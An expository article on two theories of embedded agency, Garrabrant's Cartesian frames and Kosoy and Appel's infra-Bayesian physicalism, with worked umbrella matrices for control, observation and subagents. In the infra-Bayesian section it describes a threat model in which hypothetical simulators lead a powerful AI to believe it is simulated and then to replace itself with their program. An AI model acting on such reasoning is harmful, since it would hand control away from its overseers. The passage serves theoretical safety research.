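# Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: Two Ways to Do Without a Fixed Line Between Agent and Environment

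## The fixed boundary and the problems it causes

Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian physicalism are two mathematical theories of agency, or what it means for something to have options, learn about the world and act on it. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, introduced Cartesian frames in a series of online posts in October 2020. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021. Both theories respond to an assumption made in most formal work on rational action, that the world is already divided into an agent and an environment, which affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. This division is called a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

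### The cybernetic agent model and AIXI

Garrabrant calls the standard picture the cybernetic agent model. At each time step, the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation, often with a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's history is the record of everything it has seen and done so far, and a policy is a function from histories to next actions. In this model, a policy completely specifies an agent.

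The agent usually does not know what environment it faces, so it works with hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule for predicting the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. The agent also needs a prior, which is a set of weights on the hypotheses before any evidence. A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) relates the most general prior of this kind to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

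AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is the ideal case of the model. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that every extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand. At step $k$ of a run that ends at step $m$, AIXI picks its action by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

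The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question when a universal computer $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send back at each step and select the agent's best action at every later step. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total.

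Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run AIXI itself, because its rule requires summing over all programs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the agent is therefore more computationally powerful than anything it reasons about. It could not appear in any of its own hypotheses.

### The agent inside the world

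Abram Demski and Garrabrant illustrate their complaint with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, and Demski and Garrabrant hold that nobody has a comparable theory of her.

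A small problem shows what can go wrong without the boundary. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Alexei would treat the payoff as a function of his action, try both inputs and take the ten. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may learn which bill it will take, and then calculating the expected value of the other bill involves dividing by the zero probability of taking it. Reasoning by proof instead of probability can be worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the five yields more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", it would take the five, and the second half of the sentence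 would be true only because its condition is false. So the agent can prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and by Löb's theorem, any sentence with that property is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

A fixed boundary makes "what if I did otherwise?" an easy question, which is a good part of why theorists have kept it. How to answer the question without one remains an open problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a dualist agent with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. It examines the most direct repair, using one universal prior to predict both the agent's actions and its observations. Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that this repair fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops agents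 that are part of the universe they model and estimate the consequences of an action by conditioning on it. This conditioning is well defined only while the agent gives each of its actions some probability.

### Garrabrant's two objections

Garrabrant opens *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post of his series, with two faults of the traditional models. First, they treat agent and environment as primitives, joined by a simple and stable relation of inputs to outputs. The modeller has to specify the outputs before the analysis starts, and there is often no good way to choose them. When a person speaks, for example, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. Second, the models cannot easily represent agents that overlap. Game theory divides the world into players and everything else, and it has no place for a player who is part of another player. Yet people often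 describe agents as parts of other agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a corporation, which acts as one agent at one level of description, while its sales and finance departments are agents at another level and a personal assistant is an agent at a third.

The other fault is that the traditional models assume a particular way of dividing the world into variables and do not allow a switch to a different one. Garrabrant compares his approach with the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who starts from a list of variables and a joint probability distribution over them, and derives a diagram of what causes what. Garrabrant wants to derive time, control and observation in a similar spirit, but without taking the variables as given. He goes further in a footnote, suggesting that the world may have no single true set of variables,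 though he says he will not try to justify this there.

Neither objection rejects dualism itself. Garrabrant regards the split between agent and environment as a useful simplification that works better in some contexts than in others, and he wants to keep what is useful about it while treating it as an approximation. He objects to making the split an axiom, because that leaves no way to examine it within the theory.

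### Kosoy and Appel's objections

Kosoy and Appel approach the boundary through learning. They ask what an agent would have to believe, and how much it would have to learn, if all its hypotheses had to take the form used in the cybernetic model. MIRI calls the problem of doing without that form naturalized induction.

AIXI cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. The laws describe quantum fields or particles, with no observer in a special place, whereas AIXI needs predictions of its own inputs, such as the pixel values of a camera. A hypothesis must therefore also contain a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the universe, translates physical states into its observations, and translates its actions into physical effects. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous" next to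 the simple equations of the theory. She and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. The simplicity prior was adopted because the world was expected to follow simple laws, but if they are right, it applies to hypotheses that consist mostly of a bridge rule.

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a natural objection. Picking out one computer in the universe and saying how to read its camera may take a considerable number of bits, but Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI rests, learns quickly. The number of mistakes it makes before it predicts as well as a given hypothesis is bounded by roughly the length of that hypothesis in bits. A thousand-bit bridge rule would then add something like a thousand bits' worth of errors, which is little for a machine that receives millions of observations.

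Their first answer is that the bound covers prediction by an ideal reasoner. For practical algorithms, and for agents that must act in order to learn, the difficulty of learning a hypothesis can grow much faster than the length of its description. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering an *n*-digit binary password, and may try as often as it likes. Specifying the password makes the correct hypothesis only *n* bits longer than a bare description of the game. But each failed attempt rules out only one password, so the time needed to learn grows as $2^n$. With 20 extra bits there are about a million possible passwords, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

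The example refutes the general claim that a few more bits never matter much. It is weaker as evidence about bridge rules, because a password is designed to be a worst case. An agent that is wrong about how its camera works will usually see the error in the next image, which will also give it some information about how the camera does work. Kosoy and Appel's second answer does not depend on the speed of learning. Specifying how a robot's computer connects to the universe is about as hard as specifying how a random clump of dust in outer space would, so an agent with a simplicity prior starts out finding it as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the robot. It needs data to rule out being the dust, which any sensible use of Occam's razor would have ruled out in advance.

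The next objection is that a Cartesian agent will be seriously unsure what happens after any event that is simple from its own point of view, however insignificant the event is physically. For example, someone might throw a towel over the camera of an AI system that has so far believed in ordinary physics plus a bridge rule, turning all the pixels black. On a rival hypothesis, ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and from then on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has a different value. A physicist would dismiss this because the laws of nature don't depend on whether a camera is covered. For a Cartesian agent, though, "all pixels are black" is among the shortest conditions it can write down. The rival needs only that condition and a new value for the constant, which, as Filan points out, could even be a simpler number than the real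 one. If the addition takes ten bits to specify, the rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and it keeps that share until the towel lands because the two make identical predictions up to then. Many other rivals that predict different things after that moment are just as short, which adds to the agent's uncertainty.

Cartesian agents also have trouble reasoning about their own origins. People count it in favour of the theory of evolution that it explains why people exist, and they then use the theory to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The cybernetic model assumes the agent's existence, so there is nothing to explain. Kosoy told Filan that what happened before the agent existed is not defined for it. That seems too strong for AIXI, because some of its programs could simulate a universe from its beginning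 and attach a bridge rule at the point where the agent's observations start. But such an agent still cannot favour a theory for making its existence likely, because all of its hypotheses assume that it exists. For the same reason, they cannot represent its destruction.

The last objection, which Kosoy credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sounds absurd at first, as she admits. Imagine intelligent beings in a purely hypothetical universe who want to influence ours and know that people here are about to build a powerful AI. They simulate what that AI would see and write the result into physical quantities that are very easy to describe in their universe, something like the spins of electrons. The AI now has two kinds of hypothesis that fit all its data. It could be a machine on Earth, which takes a long and arbitrary-looking bridge rule to describe, or it could be inside the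 simulation, which takes only a short one. If the second description is shorter by a hundred bits, a simplicity prior favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$, and the AI becomes practically certain that it is being simulated. From then on the simulators control its predictions. They can wait for the right moment and have the simulation show that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The prediction is false in our universe, but the AI finds this out only after it has replaced itself.

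This can happen even if the simulators don't exist, as long as the AI takes the hypothesis seriously and can work out in some detail what such beings would want. That is a demanding condition, so the problem would not affect a weaker system. The scenario also weakens the reply that a few hundred extra bits matter little because they add only a bounded number of errors. A single error at an irreversible moment can be fatal, and if the rival hypothesis predicts perfectly until then, no ordinary caution can make up for a handicap of several hundred bits.

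Kosoy qualifies the whole case by noting that a Cartesian agent might arrive at a physicalist view by itself, as one of its hypotheses. AIXI cannot, because the hypothesis would have to include the agent's own source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite code. An agent with access to a computer that can run short versions of its program perhaps could, and some of the problems would then shrink. The problems with the bridge rule, the towel and the simulators all depend on the simplicity prior, since they arise from description length. An agent with a different prior might avoid them, but the objection from origins and both of Garrabrant's objections apply to the boundary under any prior.

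Garrabrant keeps a line between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways of dividing up the same set of possible worlds, so a theorist can redraw it and compare the results. Kosoy and Appel remove the line, describe the universe from no one's point of view, and have the agent search that description for the places where its own program is running.

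## Cartesian frames: many ways to split one set of worlds

A Cartesian frame begins with a set $W$ of possible worlds. Each world is usually a complete history of everything that happens, but the definition does not require this, and the members of $W$ can also be rough descriptions, or even numbers that stand for payoffs. A frame over $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each set and returns the world that results:

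$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

When both sets are finite, a matrix shows the whole frame. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's options, and the entries are worlds:

$$C = \begin{array}{c|cc} & e_1 & e_2 \\ \hline a_1 & w_{11} & w_{12} \\ a_2 & w_{21} & w_{22} \\ a_3 & w_{31} & w_{32} \end{array}$$

Here $a_3 \cdot e_1 = w_{31}$, so if the agent takes option $a_3$ and the environment takes option $e_1$, the result is world $w_{31}$.

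Garrabrant and colleagues introduce a frame as a generalised decision matrix. They count two rows with identical entries as the same option, since the choice between them makes no difference to the outcome. Mathematicians already knew frames as Chu spaces, which generalise matrices, algebras and partially ordered sets. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as descriptions of agency, and this interpretation raises different mathematical questions. "Cartesian" refers both to the dualism of Descartes and to the Cartesian product $A \times E$, the set of all pairs of an agent option and an environment option.

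### What an agent could do

A frame has no time steps, no channel for observations and no reward. Garrabrant describes its rows as possible ways the agent can choose to be, so a row can be a single action or a policy that covers a whole year.

Each column has an entry for every row, so it specifies what would happen under every option, including the ones the agent doesn't take. Garrabrant suggests thinking of $E$ as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". The agent in the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills had to work out what would happen under each option, but in a frame, whoever writes down the matrix provides those outcomes.

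The matrix does not specify what the agent will do or should do. Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best, whereas Garrabrant and his co-authors study the set itself. They leave probability for later work, and without probabilities over the columns, the theory cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes only three things as basic: the agent's ability to choose freely between options, the possible ways those options correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in some coarse model of the world.

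Many frames can share one set of worlds. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series in his Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, its environment is the playing field and the opposing team. If a single player is the agent, the environment also includes the player's teammates. The match is the same in both cases. In a later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes a boundary, which sorts the objects in the world into those inside and those outside, from a frame, which factors the possible states of the world into two independent parts. He considers frames more general, because every boundary can be recast as a frame but not the other way round.

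Since inputs, outputs and time are not in the definition, Garrabrant has to recover them from the pattern of entries in the matrix. He compares this to a problem about games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of some money and the other accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In his version the first player offers either 6 or 3 out of 12. The second player then has four policies, and the table gives the first player's payoff followed by the second's:

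| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| Accept only 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Accept only 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Reject both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A game tree would show that the offer comes first and that the second player sees it before answering. Without its labels, the table shows only which combinations lead to the same result. Garrabrant wants to know when that pattern is enough to reconstruct who moved first and who knew what.

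### Control: an umbrella chosen blind

Garrabrant's replacement for an output is a property of the world that the agent can bring about or rule out. A property is simply a subset $S$ of $W$. The property "woolly mammoths exist", for instance, is the set of all worlds that contain woolly mammoths. He defines three sets of properties:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{Ensure}(C) &= \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A \;\; \forall e \in E, \;\; a \cdot e \in S\} \\ \mathrm{Prevent}(C) &= \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A \;\; \forall e \in E, \;\; a \cdot e \notin S\} \\ \mathrm{Ctrl}(C) &= \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C) \end{aligned}$$

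The agent can ensure $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$, and it can prevent $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside. It controls $S$ if it can do both. This is close to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition, quoted by Garrabrant and his co-authors, of an act as a proposition the agent has the power to make true if he pleases. It also removes the need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, since both count if the speaker can ensure both.

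Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella ($u$) or not ($n$) without knowing whether there will be rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). There are four worlds, and $ur$ is the one with an umbrella and rain:

$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

The two rows are $\{ur, us\}$ and $\{nr, ns\}$. The agent can ensure either row, and any larger set that contains one, because an agent that can guarantee a property can also guarantee anything weaker. The seven ensurable sets are therefore the two rows, the four sets of three worlds and $W$ itself. The preventable sets are the complements of these, namely the two rows, the four sets of one world and the empty set. Only the two rows are both ensurable and preventable.

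$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_1) = \{\{ur, us\}, \{nr, ns\}\}$$

The agent controls only whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure "umbrella or rain" by taking the umbrella, but it cannot prevent that outcome, because it might rain whatever the agent does.

### Observation: choosing after seeing the weather

For inputs, Garrabrant asks what the agent can make its choices depend on. Take a property $S$ and two options $a_0$ and $a_1$. The agent might want to follow the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". An option $a$ carries out this policy if, for every $e$ in $E$,

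$$a \cdot e \in S \;\Rightarrow\; a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

Garrabrant writes $\mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)$ for the set of options that do this. A property is observable when the set is never empty:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \forall a_0, a_1 \in A \;\; \exists a \in A, \;\; a \in \mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)\}$$

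This is a closure condition on the agent's options. If two options are in $A$, every way of switching between them according to $S$ must also be in $A$.

In $C_1$ the agent cannot observe rain, which is the set $\{ur, nr\}$, because the policy "take the umbrella if it rains, and otherwise leave it" would need the row $(ur, ns)$, which the matrix lacks. The only observable sets are the empty set and $W$, which every agent can observe trivially, since a policy that depends on either one always picks the same action.

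In the second version, the agent sees the weather first, so it gains the options of carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains ($u \leftrightarrow r$) and exactly when it is sunny ($u \leftrightarrow s$).

$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us \end{array}$$

The agent can now ensure nine sets: the four rows, the four sets of three worlds, and $W$. It can prevent the four rows, the four single worlds and the empty set. It controls the four rows because it can both ensure and prevent them. It can also observe whether it rains, because the matrix contains every combination of an entry from the first column with an entry from the second. For any two rows, there is therefore a row that matches one if it rains and the other if it doesn't.

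$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{Ctrl}(C_2) &= \{\{ur, us\}, \{nr, ns\}, \{ur, ns\}, \{nr, us\}\} \\ \mathrm{Obs}(C_2) &= \{\{\}, \{ur, nr\}, \{us, ns\}, W\} \end{aligned}$$

Four worlds can form six pairs. The agent controls four of these pairs and can observe the other two, rain and sun.

The matrix deliberately does not distinguish the agent's basic actions from policies built out of them. It is natural to treat "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as the actions and the two new rows as policies, but Garrabrant points out that the reverse works equally well. The basic choice could be whether the umbrella should match the rain or match the sun. Always carrying it would then be the complicated policy, because the agent would have to switch between the two according to the weather.

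The definition is strict, since one missing policy is enough to fail it, however pointless that policy is. If we delete the row $u \leftrightarrow s$ from $C_2$, the agent can still take its umbrella exactly when it rains, which most people would accept as proof that it can see the weather. But it can no longer follow the policy "leave the umbrella if it rains, and otherwise take it", so by this definition it doesn't observe rain. Garrabrant hopes that deriving inputs instead of assuming them will make it easier to describe partial and approximate inputs, but this definition doesn't allow for degrees of observation.

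Gaining options never reduces what an agent controls, but it can reduce what the agent observes. An agent whose only option is $u$ observes everything, because it has no options to switch between. Adding $n$ gives $C_1$, where the agent observes nothing of interest. Adding the two conditional rows lets it observe the weather again.

An agent that can observe some properties can also observe their logical combinations. If it can observe $S$, it can observe "not $S$" by swapping $a_0$ and $a_1$. If it can also observe $T$, it can observe "$S$ or $T$" by first finding an option $a_2$ for "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$", and then an option for "if $T$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_2$". Standard models separate what reaches the agent's senses from what it could infer. In a Cartesian frame, the agent observes everything that follows logically from its observations, so there is no obvious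 place for logical uncertainty.

### The meteor

Garrabrant's third version adds an environment $m$ in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. The agent then never faces a choice about umbrellas, so every row has the same entry in that column, a new world that he also calls $m$.

$$C_3 = \begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m \\ \hline u & ur & us & m \\ n & nr & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m \end{array}$$

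Every row now contains $m$, so every ensurable set does too. There are nine of them: the four rows, the four sets that consist of $m$ and three other worlds, and $W$. The nine preventable sets are the same as in $C_2$, and none contains $m$. The two lists have nothing in common, and the agent controls nothing at all:

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_3) = \{\}$$

It can still observe rain and sun, and by the definition it can also observe the meteor, the set $\{m\}$. All unions of these three sets are observable too, so there are eight observable sets, counting the empty set and $W$.

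Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, a frame can include the possibility that the agent never exists, as a column in which its options make no difference. But a small chance of never being born leaves the agent in $C_3$ with no controllables, even though it is as capable as the agent in $C_2$ whenever it exists. The agent in $C_3$ can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor, which is the set $\{ur, us, m\}$. Garrabrant says that one could avoid this odd result by counting ensurable properties as the agent's outputs. He prefers controllables because they have other convenient features, and because a later operation in the series lets him say that the agent has controllables on the assumption that no meteor strikes.

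### Nothing is both controllable and observable

In all three umbrella frames, the controllable and observable sets don't overlap. Garrabrant proves that this holds whenever the environment has at least one option. The proof depends on the lemma that if $S$ is observable, then every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it.

Suppose that $S$ is observable and that some column $e$ is mixed. Then there is an option $a_0$ with $a_0 \cdot e$ outside $S$ and an option $a_1$ with $a_1 \cdot e$ inside $S$. Since $S$ is observable, the agent has an option $a$ that carries out "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". If the world $a \cdot e$ is inside $S$, then $a$ must copy $a_0$, so $a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$. If it is outside $S$, then $a$ must copy $a_1$, so $a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside $S$. Both cases are contradictory,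 so no column can be mixed.

The theorem follows quickly. Suppose that $S$ is both controllable and observable, and pick any column $e$. Because the agent can ensure $S$, it has an option whose entry in column $e$ is inside $S$. Because it can prevent $S$, it has another whose entry in the same column is outside $S$. The column is mixed, which the lemma rules out. Hence

$$E \neq \{\} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Ctrl}(C) \cap \mathrm{Obs}(C) = \{\}.$$

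The condition on $E$ is necessary. If an agent has options but the matrix has no columns, every statement about "all $e$ in $E$" is true by default, so every property is both controllable and observable.

The contradiction in the lemma has the same structure as the liar paradox. If "the light is on" refers to the light's final state, an agent that controls the light cannot follow the instruction "if the light is on, turn it off, and if it is off, turn it on". The instruction normally makes sense because the light has one state before the agent acts and another after. In a frame whose worlds are whole histories, these are two properties, and the agent observes the earlier one and controls the later one. Garrabrant takes this as a hint that a direction of time can be derived from frames.

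The lemma's condition is necessary but not sufficient. In $C_1$ the first column lies entirely inside "rain" and the second entirely outside, yet the agent cannot observe rain because it lacks the conditional options. The lemma also shows that an agent can ensure an observable property only if the property is inevitable. If one row lies entirely inside $S$, every column has an entry in $S$. If $S$ is also observable, every column, and therefore the whole matrix, must lie entirely inside $S$.

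### All-powerful and powerless agents

The theorem has some consequences that clash with the ordinary meaning of "observe". Garrabrant illustrates them with two more frames over the four umbrella worlds. In the first, the agent chooses both the umbrella and the weather, so the matrix has four rows and one column. The agent controls 14 of the 16 subsets, all except the empty set and $W$, and by the theorem it can observe only those two. The second frame transposes the matrix, giving one row and four columns. The agent now has a single option, so it controls nothing, and it can observe all 16 subsets.

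For Garrabrant, an agent in a frame observes whatever it can condition its choices on, whether or not it goes to look. A bystander with only one option meets this requirement trivially, since "if it rains, do the only thing I can do, and otherwise do the only thing I can do" describes that option. An all-powerful agent fails because it could use its power to falsify whatever it was supposed to be conditioning on. One would expect the reverse, with the all-powerful agent knowing everything and the bystander nothing in particular. The unborn agent "observes" the meteor for the same reason the bystander observes the weather. Once the meteor strikes, all the rows agree, so the policy "if there is a meteor, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$" is the same as $a_1$.

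These answers make the definitions consistent, but they also show that the definitions are far from capturing knowledge. $\mathrm{Obs}(C)$ would be a poor measure of how well informed an agent is, because the quickest way to increase it is to remove the agent's options. It reflects the agent's information only when the agent has real alternatives, as in $C_2$.

### Where the agent's freedom comes from

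A reader of Garrabrant's post objected to his remark that the agent has the freedom to choose between several possibilities. The reader asked where this freedom is, if freedom means not being wholly constrained by prior causes. In a deterministic universe, the past settles which row the agent will take, and the other rows describe things that were never going to happen.

Shah acknowledges that frames take choice as fundamental and so cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws. They describe what agency looks like from the inside, and they are appropriate if one has already decided to model some part of the world as making choices. The mathematics does not require that decision to be sensible. In Shah's deliberately unnatural example, the agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets in its environment either melt or don't. The world is hot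 if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, or prevent a hot world by not trapping it. Because the theory allows the atmosphere to be an agent just as it allows a person to be one, it does not help identify the agents in a physical system.

Garrabrant's post suggests a reply that concedes less. He imagines the real world as a huge static object. Some parts of it behave like functions, in that the state of one part can be worked out from the state of another, whatever the rest of the world is like. He sees the relation between an agent's options and their results as a special case of this. A pocket calculator has a definite answer to $17 \times 23$ even if physics guarantees that nobody will ever type it in, and an agent can likewise have a definite result for an option it was never going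 to take. On this view, freedom is a kind of dependence that can exist even if physical laws determine every choice.

That seems right, and it deals with the complaint about prior causes, but it leaves open how to fill in the rows that don't happen. With a calculator, we know which keys to imagine pressed and which parts to hold fixed. For an agent made of the same material as everything around it, the laws of physics don't determine what to hold fixed while we imagine it choosing differently. A frame includes an answer to that question, but not how anyone arrived at it.

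### Reversible physics

Another reader's objection concerns the function from pairs of options to worlds. The reader argued that a frame would be uninteresting if every pair led to a different world, because the world would then be only a record of the two choices. An interesting frame must send some pairs to the same world. But the microscopic laws of physics, as the reader understood them, are reversible, so they never turn two different states into the same one. $W$ therefore has to be a coarser model that somebody has constructed, not the set of exact physical histories.

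The definition of observability makes this objection stronger than the reader claimed. Suppose that no two pairs of option and environment lead to the same world. Let $S$ be a property the agent can observe, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be two different options. An option that carries out "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$" has to agree with $a_0$ or $a_1$ in each column. Different options never lead to the same world, so this option must be $a_0$ or $a_1$ itself. If it is $a_0$, its whole row lies inside $S$, and by the lemma so does the whole matrix. If it is $a_1$, the whole matrix lies outside $S$. Under this assumption, an agent with at least two options can observe only properties that are always true or never true.

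The umbrella frames fit this result. $C_1$ has four pairs and four worlds, and its agent observes nothing of interest. $C_2$ has eight pairs but still only four worlds, because on a rainy day "always carry the umbrella" and "carry it only if it rains" both lead to $ur$. In a real person these policies would correspond to different brain states, so an exact physical description would distinguish them even when both produce the same behaviour. The agent in $C_2$ can observe the rain only because $W$ omits that difference.

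Garrabrant can accept all of this. One of the three things he takes as basic is a notion of when two histories count as the same, and in his outline of the series he says he will show that observability depends on the level of description as well as on the observer and the thing observed. But the objection does identify a drawback. A theorist who uses frames no longer has to specify an agent's inputs and outputs in advance, but must specify which differences between worlds matter, and that choice can determine whether the agent observes anything.

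The reader also asked what is gained by putting several frames on the same $W$ if $W$ is an abstraction made to suit one agent, and guessed that the answer involved subagents. Shah's example of a sports team supports this guess. A description of the match detailed enough to record what each player does works for both the team and any of its players, so a coarse model can suit more than one agent, even though someone had to choose it.

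## Redrawing the line: subagents, coarser worlds and time

A sports team and one of its players can be the agents of two different frames over the same matches, but the definitions so far give no way to relate the frames or to say that the player belongs to the team. Garrabrant compares frames using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Most of his series is about these comparisons.

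### Using one agent in place of another

Take two frames $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$ over the same worlds. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ is a pair of functions

$$g : A \to B, \qquad h : F \to E, \qquad \text{with} \quad a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

The function $g$ translates options of $C$'s agent into options of $D$'s agent, while $h$ runs in the opposite direction, translating options of $D$'s environment into options of $C$'s environment. Shah reads a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of $C$ stand in for the agent of $D$. Suppose that $C$'s agent picks $a$ and $D$'s environment picks $f$. Looking up $g(a) \star f$ in $D$'s matrix must then give the same world as looking up $a \cdot h(f)$ in $C$'s matrix.

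In the umbrella example, there is a morphism from $C_1$, where the agent chooses without seeing the weather, to $C_2$, where it sees the weather first. This morphism sends every option and every kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from $C_2$ to $C_1$. Because the worlds record the weather, such a morphism would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun, but $C_1$ has no row that matches "carry the umbrella exactly when it rains".

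So a morphism from $C$ to $D$ means, roughly, that $D$'s agent is at least as powerful as $C$'s. If $a$ guarantees a property in $C$, then $g(a)$ guarantees it in $D$, because every entry in the row of $g(a)$ also appears in the row of $a$. If the meteor counts as a possible world for both frames, there is also a morphism from $C_3$ to $C_2$, and the agent that might never be born is weaker.

Some differences between frames don't matter, so Garrabrant and colleagues delete every duplicate row and column from a frame's matrix and call the result its biextensional collapse. Two frames are equivalent, written $C \simeq D$, if their collapsed matrices differ only in the names of the rows and columns. The entries have to match exactly, since both frames refer to the same worlds.

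### Two definitions of a subagent

The categorical definition of a subagent uses a frame $\bot$, whose agent picks a world and whose environment has only one option. A morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ amounts to choosing one column $e$ of $C$, since it sends each of the agent's options $a$ to the world $a \cdot e$. $C$ is a subagent of $D$, written $C \triangleleft D$, if every morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ is a morphism from $C$ to $D$ followed by a morphism from $D$ to $\bot$.

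In terms of columns, this means that for every situation $e$ the smaller agent might face, there is a situation $f$ for the larger agent and a morphism $(g, h)$ from $C$ to $D$ with $h(f) = e$. The morphism may differ between columns. This makes sense for a team, because the team action that results from one player's move depends on what the other players do.

The other definition describes the smaller agent as playing a game over the larger agent's choices. Let $Z = (X, Y, \diamond)$ be a frame whose "worlds" are the options of $D$'s agent. A player with options $X$ and the rest of the team with options $Y$ together settle what the team does, and the team then meets its own environment $F$. From the player's point of view, teammates and outside world are all environment, so the player's frame is

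$$(X,\; Y \times F,\; \bullet), \qquad x \bullet (y, f) = (x \diamond y) \star f.$$

$C$ is a subagent of $D$ if some $Z$ yields a frame equivalent to $C$. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that the two definitions agree, that every agent is a subagent of itself, and that a subagent of a subagent of $D$ is a subagent of $D$.

One agent can be weaker than another without being its subagent. The agent in $C_3$ is weaker than the agent in $C_2$, but it isn't its subagent, because no situation that the agent in $C_2$ can face contains a meteor.

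### Commitments and teams

An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. The agent in $C_1$ is an additive subagent of the agent in $C_2$, because it has only the options that the agent in $C_2$ would keep after promising to ignore the weather. An agent and its additive subagent can therefore be the same person before and after a commitment, or two different agents.

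A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. The definition requires that every option of the larger agent occur somewhere in $Z$, so the member and the rest of the team can together do anything that the team can do. Shah's example is a game in which Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a big red button. The worlds record only whether anyone pressed it (1) or nobody did (0):

$$\text{Team} = \begin{array}{c|c} & \cdot \\ \hline \text{press} & 1 \\ \text{don't} & 0 \end{array} \qquad\qquad \text{Alice} = \begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{Bob presses} & \text{Bob doesn't} \\ \hline \text{press} & 1 & 1 \\ \text{don't} & 1 & 0 \end{array}$$

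The team controls the button. Alice can ensure that someone presses it, but she cannot prevent it, so she controls nothing. Bob's frame looks exactly like hers.

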